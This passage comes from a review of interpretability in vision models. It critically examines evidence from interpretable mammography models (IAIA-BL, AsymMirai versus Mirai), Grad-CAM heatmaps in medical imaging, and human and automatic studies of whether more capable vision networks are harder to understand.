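| AUC, margin type | 0.95 (0.91–1.00) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) |
| AUC, cancer | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | – | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) |
| Highlighted pixels inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45%, with Grad-CAM |
| Highlighted pixels on the relevant margin | 41% | 24% | 21%, with Grad-CAM |

Barnett and colleagues claim no loss of accuracy for margin type, which fits the table. For cancer, the interpretable model scores 3 points lower, but with 75 test cases the true gap could be zero or much larger. The comparison also isn't fully matched, because only IAIA-BL learned from the radiologist's marks, while the researchers gave the black box an advantage by picking the version with the highest accuracy on the test images. All the images came from one institution, so the study can't show whether either model would work elsewhere.

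The paper concludes from the last two rows that the other models use tissue outside the mass and shouldn't be used in practice. For VGG-16, this conclusion depends on Grad-CAM, which is only approximate on that network, and the paper warns that Grad-CAM's maps may not match the model's decisions. The 51% for ProtoPNet is better evidence, because those maps come from the similarities the network uses to predict. IAIA-BL scores high partly because it was trained to keep its activity in the marked areas.

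Barnett and colleagues say that a more accurate cancer score would change little by itself. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so scores of 5% and 95% lead to the same decision. They think a radiologist who can follow the model's reasoning might decide differently, but they left experiments with radiologists to future work.

### Comparing the left and right breast

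The second model, AsymMirai, simplifies a black-box model called Mirai, which estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. Mirai takes as input the four images from a routine screening, two views of each breast. A ResNet-18 turns each image into features, a transformer combines the features, and further layers compute a risk for each year.

In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) noticed that Mirai always predicted a low risk when they replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other, even if the picture contained a lesion that needed attention. Mirai therefore seemed to depend heavily on differences between the breasts. The researchers kept Mirai's ResNet-18 and replaced everything after it with a direct comparison of the two breasts.

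AsymMirai flips the features of one breast so that they line up with the other and measures how much they differ at each position. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), which extends the idea to a series of screenings, writes this step as

$$D_{hw}=\sqrt{\sum_c\big(L_{c,hw}-R^F_{c,hw}\big)^2}$$

where $L$ holds the left breast's features, $R^F$ the flipped right breast's features, and $h$ and $w$ give the position. If a position has features (3, 1) on the left and (0, 5) on the right, the difference is 5. AsymMirai finds the window with the largest difference in each of the two views and averages the two results. Each window covers a twenty-fifth of the image, so a radiologist can see which tissue produced the score, though not what the ResNet-18 detected in it.

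The researchers compared the models on screenings from Emory University's EMBED dataset, with 16,314 patients at one year and 5,419 at five.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai, AUC | Mirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) |
| 2 | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) |
| 3 | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) |
| 4 | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) |
| 5 | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) |

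The interpretable model is 4 to 5 points worse than the black-box model. The paper describes their performance as similar and points out that the intervals overlap. But both models scored the same women, and the difference is significant at every horizon in the paper's own test for that situation. The one-year figures mean less than the others because the cancer may already be present at the screening.

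The true gap between Mirai and AsymMirai may be larger than 5 points, because AsymMirai was trained on other patients from EMBED, Emory's dataset, while Mirai had never seen data from Emory. Ding, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SideAge-RiskNet*, tested both models on a different selection of EMBED screenings and got five-year AUCs of 0.72 for Mirai and 0.63 for AsymMirai. At the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, which was new to both models, Mirai scored 0.64 and AsymMirai 0.53, little better than guessing. The Cedars-Sinai test had only 248 examinations, and Ding and colleagues were promoting their own model, but neither result suggests that the gap is smaller than 5 points.

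The gap also varies between groups of women. In the AsymMirai paper, the five-year gap is 1 point for women under 50 and 7 points for those between 50 and 70. It is 4 points for white women and 7 for African American women, for whom both models are less accurate. These differences are uncertain, but a hospital would want to know about them before choosing the simpler model.

In return, the hospital can notice some mistakes. AsymMirai gave moderate or high scores to three women who didn't develop cancer, and radiologists could see the likely reasons in its windows: an implant missing from one view, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits. Mirai correctly gave the woman with the implant a low risk but ranked the other two in the 84th and 95th percentiles, with nothing to show why.

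AsymMirai's three-year AUC rose to 0.92 among 183 women whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This figure isn't comparable to Mirai's 0.72, which covers all women. The group is also small, and the researchers found that most of its members had breasts that changed little and a very low risk of cancer.

AsymMirai is less successful as an explanation of Mirai. The correlation between their scores is about 0.7, so each model's scores account for only about half of the variation in the other's. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain Mirai's decision when the two models disagree.

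### Whether five points of AUC matter

A model with an AUC of 0.71 gives a woman who will develop cancer a higher risk score than one who won't 71 times in 100, and a model with an AUC of 0.66 does so 66 times. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* warns that such figures are hard to translate into clinical benefit, because a clinic has to decide whom to call for extra scans.

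Suppose that 260 of 10,000 women will develop cancer and that a clinic offers extra scans to the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the scores of women who will and won't develop cancer follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.71 would select about 77 of the 260. The simpler model, with an AUC of 0.66, would select about 61 and so miss about 16 more. Radiologists might identify some of these women by discarding high scores caused by implants or bad positioning, which would free places for others, but nobody has tested how many.

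A five-point loss is also nearly as large as the gain from replacing an older method with Mirai. In a comparison that the same review describes, Mirai reached 0.67 over five years and Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional risk formula, reached 0.61. Someone who thinks this six-point gain justifies using Mirai can't easily dismiss a five-point loss.

The choice of hospital and test images can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of model. When Donnelly and colleagues removed diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem, Mirai's five-year AUC at Emory fell from 0.76 to 0.71. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found that, on a measure similar to AUC, Mirai scored 0.63 on one brand of machine in Mexico and 0.55 on another, although the intervals were wide. A hospital should therefore compare models on its own patients before relying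 on published figures.

The external evidence is much stronger for Mirai than for AsymMirai, its interpretable rival. Mirai's developers tested it at seven hospitals, and HealthDay's *Risk Scores Generated by AI Algorithm Can ID Interval Breast Cancers* (2025) describes an analysis of 134,217 British screenings in which Mirai identified women at higher risk of cancers that appear between screenings. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* compared Mirai with three other algorithms on 112,621 British mammograms, but not with AsymMirai. On the accuracy-first view, this difference in testing is a reason to prefer Mirai for now, though it doesn't show that interpretable models can't pass the same tests.

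### Heatmaps on medical images

Many medical studies instead keep the black box and add Grad-CAM heatmaps. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for chest X-rays that the network had classified correctly. In 95 of them, the highlighted area matched the expected abnormality completely or partly, and the average plausibility rating was 4.39 out of 5. But in 9, the network appeared to respond to artefacts in the image. The heatmaps gave the researchers a reason to investigate these cases, which accuracy alone would not have identified because all 9 classifications were correct. The review left out wrong predictions, so it can't show whether heatmaps look less plausible when the network is mistaken.

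How well the maps locate a finding also depends on the network and the finding. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compared Grad-CAM maps with boxes a radiologist had drawn. Agreement was generally good, but maps from two of the three networks were relatively poor at locating nodules, the small round spots that a doctor looking for early lung cancer would care about most.

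Two methods of explaining the same prediction can produce different results. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, used both Grad-CAM and XRAI to draw maps of ten X-rays. The maps usually highlighted similar regions but sometimes differed in how much they marked and how strongly. A doctor who sees only one map cannot know that the other would have looked different.

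A map that fits the diagnosis is also easy to overinterpret. Ding and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for a woman who later developed cancer in her left breast. The map from 2.3 years before the diagnosis highlights that breast more strongly than the one from 4.4 years before. Two screenings of one selected patient can't establish their claim that this change closely follows the growth of the lesion.

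### Whether heatmaps make radiologists more accurate

The imperfections of heatmaps may not matter much if heatmaps help doctors make better decisions. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* tested Grad-CAM heatmaps with three radiologists and 912 CT images. The radiologists' accuracy was 96.7% without the heatmaps and 99.9% with them, and they read the images about 25% faster with them. If these figures are averages, the number of mistakes per radiologist fell from about 30 to about 1.

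However, the radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so having already seen them could have made the second reading faster and more accurate. The heatmaps also showed where the model had found something, so part of the improvement may come from the model's detection rather than from understanding its reasoning. A better experiment would give two groups of radiologists the same predictions, with heatmaps for only one group.

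The maps in this study were also unusually good. They missed or barely marked the lesion in only about three to five images, so the radiologists had little chance to be misled. Ghassemi and colleagues worry about cases in which the model is wrong but its explanation looks convincing. Crowd workers in the HIVE experiments tended to trust such predictions. Radiologists may do better because they know far more about what they are looking at, but this study had too few bad maps to test that.

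## Whether more capable vision models are harder to interpret

The comparisons so far, from bird photographs to mammograms, measure how much accuracy a network loses when its designers constrain it. They don't test whether, among existing models, the more accurate ones are harder to understand. Testing that requires experiments with people on ordinary black-box networks, and few researchers have run them. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) calls the work comparing models "thin" and argues that whether people can understand a model can "only be measured, not inferred".

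### Choosing between two images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included a standard vision transformer, two networks trained as part of CLIP on 400 million captioned images, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input.

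The experiment tested single units. In a convolutional network, a unit is one feature map, and its activation is the average of the map. In each trial, a crowd worker saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The worker then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. If the strongly activating images all showed stripes, for example, a zebra would be a better choice than a plain white horse. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In one version the reference images were photographs, and in the other they were synthetic pictures that a program had optimised to activate or suppress the unit.

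Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time on every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old, and ConvNeXt and the standard vision transformer scored slightly lower. Interpretability with photographs did not depend on the networks' ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. With synthetic pictures as references, interpretability fell as accuracy rose.

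The abstract says the results hint at "modern models sacrificing interpretability for accuracy". This overstates the results, since most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant and the paper calls none of them practically relevant. The decline in the tests with synthetic pictures is also doubtful evidence, because earlier researchers developed the technique for making these pictures mainly on GoogLeNet, and it may work best there. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its main settings for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice, and they left the transformers out of these tests. However, they designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller decline.

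A score of 80% also overstates how well people understand the units. The two photographs in each trial came from the extremes of the unit's activation, which made the choice as easy as possible. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, the researchers ran harder trials with less extreme photographs. People's accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance. People had learned what the most extreme images had in common, but little about how the unit responded to other images.

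### Right answers by elimination

A participant can also choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn. If one of the two new photographs shows corn, the participant can reject it and pick the other.

To see how much this matters, they repeated the task for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People would have scored 50% if the task measured only understanding of the unit, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the transformer.

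Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses the ranking. But as a share of the possible gain above baseline, which was 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 46 for the transformer, the two are tied at about 57%. The control is good evidence that a 3-point difference on this test can't be trusted, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to interpret.

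### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. They also tested features instead of single units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To get these features, they used sparse autoencoders to split the last layer of each network into parts that are each supposed to represent one thing. For each of 559 varied ImageNet photographs, they picked the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction, which gave about 6,000 features across six vision transformers.

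Two of the transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised, which means they learned from labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from very large datasets without a fixed list of classes. CLIP and SigLIP both match images with text. All six are about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. The score compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's values that are no higher than the value at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

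$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so 80% of its heatmap lies below the heatmap's average. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 40th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks in this example would score 0.35 on average. The chance score therefore still varies between features. But it is lower for features with small bright areas, so this variation can't explain why models with such features did well.

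In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature. The paper's plausibility score measures how well the description matched crops of the nine photographs, using a version of CLIP. Descriptions of the wrong feature would score about 0.19. Its agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, using a language model. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In all, 377 people passed the quality checks and gave about 13,400 responses. The table shows pointing scores multiplied by 100.

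| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The paper concludes that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. All three measures support this, but the paper tested only one supervised model of that size, ViT-B. The smaller ViT-S scores about the same as CLIP and DINOv3 on pointing. The size of ViT-B's lead also depends on how the researchers drew the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B scored 73.8 and DINOv3 72.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

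The choice of photographs may have helped the supervised models too. The researchers trained the autoencoders on ImageNet and selected features that mattered for ImageNet's classes. A model that learned from such labels probably has features that match nameable objects, which are easy to point to and describe. The foundation models might do better on images less like ImageNet's.

People felt most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on pointing and agreement. Crowd workers made a similar mistake when they judged Grad-CAM maps more focused than HiResCAM maps, which are more faithful. A researcher who judges a model's interpretability by how clear its features seem could easily rank models in the wrong order.

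### Six models and a possible trade-off

Colin and colleagues then compared each model's interpretability with its performance on three tasks: ImageNet classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to), and deciding which parts of an image belong to the same object. The table shows the correlations between the rankings.

| | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
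|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping parts of objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. The paper takes this as evidence that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, and that the lower interpretability of foundation models "is not a capability tradeoff".

With six models, though, only a very strong correlation could have been statistically significant. Elsewhere in the paper, a correlation of 0.80 just misses the usual threshold and one of 0.82 just passes it, so the cut-off is about 0.81. A rough 95% interval around the correlation of −0.60 between plausibility and ImageNet accuracy runs from −0.95 to 0.4, which includes a severe trade-off, no relationship and a moderate positive relationship.

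All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, as the trend claim predicts. The three measures of interpretability rise and fall together and all come from the same six models, so the correlations are not independent evidence. Still, the results fit a moderate trade-off at least as well as they fit no relationship. The paper also suggests a reason for a trade-off: foundation models may perform so well partly because they develop "superhuman" features that work for the task but make little sense to people.

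Comparing particular models gives better evidence against a strict trade-off. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet but score 8 points lower on pointing. DINOv3, one of the most capable of the six models, matches CLIP on pointing. Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how well people understand their features, so a developer may be able to choose a more interpretable backbone without losing accuracy.

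### What did predict interpretability

The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature is active in only a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on each heatmap with

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of their values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, the values (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1, the values (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59 and four equal values give 0.

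Across the six models, locality correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). A feature that is active only on a turtle's shell gives people something definite to point to and name, but when a feature is active over half the image, they have to guess what the active areas have in common.

The other predictor was how closely a model matches human judgments of similarity between broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset of human judgments, this correlated with the three measures at 0.84 to 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Matching human judgments of finer differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability.

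These findings come from the same six models, so they call for as much caution as the lack of a trade-off. The researchers computed about thirty correlations, and a few might look strong by chance. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant in an exact test, and only the locality results for pointing and plausibility do. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that locality and broad similarity may go together, so only one of them might explain the results.

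Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on single units and found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people did. Both results may be right, because Zimmermann and colleagues compared units rather than whole models and used a different task. Knowing where a feature appears matters more for pointing at it than for choosing between two photographs.

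If locality makes features easier to understand, it is still unclear whether increasing it would reduce accuracy. Colin and colleagues find DINOv3 encouraging because its training explicitly promotes local features, but they say the question needs direct experiments. Among the interpretable networks, BagNet and the Hindered Transformer limit which pixels a feature can depend on, and both lose accuracy. QPM only encourages each feature to be active in one place, and this preference, together with its penalty on duplicate features, slightly raised accuracy. Locality in Colin and colleagues' sense also concerns where a feature is active, so increasing it may well reduce accuracy very little.

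### A positive correlation without human judges

*Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the more accurate of fourteen ordinary networks were also more interpretable, the opposite of the claimed trend. Its measure, the Inherent Interpretability Score, requires no human participants. The score is based on how much of a network's accuracy remains when a classifier is given only concept scores instead of the network's own features.

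First, they collect a library of concepts. For ImageNet, one library consists of 4,751 phrases, which they generate with GPT-3 and label with CLIP, much as in the label-free bottleneck. (Other libraries use groups of image patches.) They turn the network's features into one score per concept, set a share $s$ of the scores to zero for each image, starting with the weakest, and train a linear classifier on the rest. They then divide this classifier's accuracy by the accuracy of a classifier on the original features and average the ratio over all values of $s$:

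$$\text{IIS}=\int_0^1\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{concepts}}(s)}{\text{Acc}_{\text{features}}}\,ds$$

On CUB-200, for example, the score rises from 0.695 for ResNet-18 (63.4% accuracy) to 0.780 for ResNet-152 (68.0% accuracy). On ImageNet, predicting through the concepts lowers the accuracy of a base-sized vision transformer by 2.1 points, from 80.6% to 78.5%, and that of a large one by only 1.1 points, from 88.0% to 86.9%.

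This suggests that concept bottlenecks lose less accuracy on a stronger backbone, but it is much weaker evidence that people understand the stronger backbone better. With 4,751 concepts, setting 90% of the scores to zero still leaves about 475 concepts for every image. Nine-tenths of the range that the formula averages over therefore consists of explanations with at least about 475 concepts, while explanations with around five make up only about a thousandth of it.

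The more accurate networks also keep more of their accuracy when few concepts remain, so long explanations aren't the whole problem. But nobody checked whether a concept score measures the concept it is named after. Srivastava and colleagues showed that even random mixtures of features can preserve a network's accuracy if there are enough of them. A strong network separates the classes clearly, so a classifier can lose a lot of information and still get most images right, even if a person couldn't make sense of what is left.

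Shen and colleagues report that a network gets a high score early in training because its accuracy is about equally poor with and without the concepts. They say this doesn't affect the use of the score on fully trained networks. But a network that has learned almost nothing has few features for anyone to understand, so the score must be measuring something other than interpretability.

The score and the human tests also give opposite results for CLIP. On CUB-200, Shen and colleagues rate a CLIP transformer above a supervised one of the same size, at 0.808 against 0.764. In the pointing task, people did worse with CLIP, at 79.7 against 86.0. The two comparisons used different datasets, but the first also favored CLIP because a CLIP model had supplied the concept labels, which CLIP's own features are good at predicting.

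Shen and colleagues also claim that making a network more interpretable improves its accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 further with a second classifier that had to work from a reduced set of concepts, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.7% to 77.4%, but the original network got no extra training. In a shorter run, the same procedure reached 76.6% with no concepts removed and 77.1% at the best setting, which removed only a tenth of them. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra training or the second classifier. The "concepts" were also unnamed directions that the network had learned itself.

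One advantage of Shen and colleagues' study over the human experiments is that it compares networks of the same design at different sizes. Colin and colleagues have only one such pair, ViT-S and ViT-B. The larger model scored higher on pointing and agreement and about the same on plausibility, which fits Shen and colleagues' conclusion better than it fits the trend claim. One pair isn't conclusive, but it suggests that making a supervised model larger doesn't necessarily make its features harder to understand.

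### When automatic scores can replace people

Other studies have found that scores computed without people can be misleading. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) tested how well people could recognise emotions in photographs of faces when they saw only the pixels that different heatmap methods ranked highest. Plain gradients helped people least, but in some cases they gave the best results when a neural network did the task instead.

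*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that common measures for sparse autoencoders on images, such as how few features are active at once, did not correlate with each other or with a score based on descriptions of the features. To compute the score, one language model describes a feature from captions of image patches, and a second uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other patches. The researchers checked the score in a study with people.

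An automatic score may still be useful if researchers first check it against people's judgments. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced one that correlates well with existing human measurements. Researchers could use it to compare far more than six or nine networks, which is the most important step in testing the claimed trend. But such a score can be only as good as the human data it is checked against. If those data come from the two-choice task, a unit could score well because people can guess by elimination.

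### Models that answer open questions

All three main studies concern the features of networks that classify images or turn them into vectors. Many newer systems answer free-form questions about an image, typically by passing the output of an image encoder such as CLIP's to a language model, which writes the answer. Colin and colleagues tested only the encoders of CLIP and SigLIP. Understanding every feature in the encoder would still not explain how the language model used those features to answer.

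The evidence from classification applies best to questions with a short list of possible answers. "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" is a classification problem with two classes, so a prototype network or a concept bottleneck could answer it. ProtoPNet and QPM are harder to apply to a request to describe everything unusual in the X-ray, because they build their explanations class by class and an open answer has no fixed list of classes. A designer would first have to decide what the readable sum should explain, such as each word or the whole answer. Grad-CAM can draw a heatmap for the score of a given answer, but that is still a post-hoc explanation.

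A fair comparison would also be harder. Two differently worded answers may both be right, so measured accuracy depends on who or what grades them. *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, a tutorial at the major computer-vision conference CVPR, describes interpretability research as fragmented and without standardised evaluation, even for vision models in general. Shen and colleagues list an interpretable way of training models that combine vision and language as future work.

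The gaps of a point or two on birds and ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy an interpretable question-answering system would lose. A bottleneck for bird species can discard anything that doesn't help to tell the species apart. A system that takes open questions might have to report the colour of a hydrant, the number of people at a table or the text on a sign. Its concepts would have to cover all of these, and the system couldn't answer questions about anything they left out.
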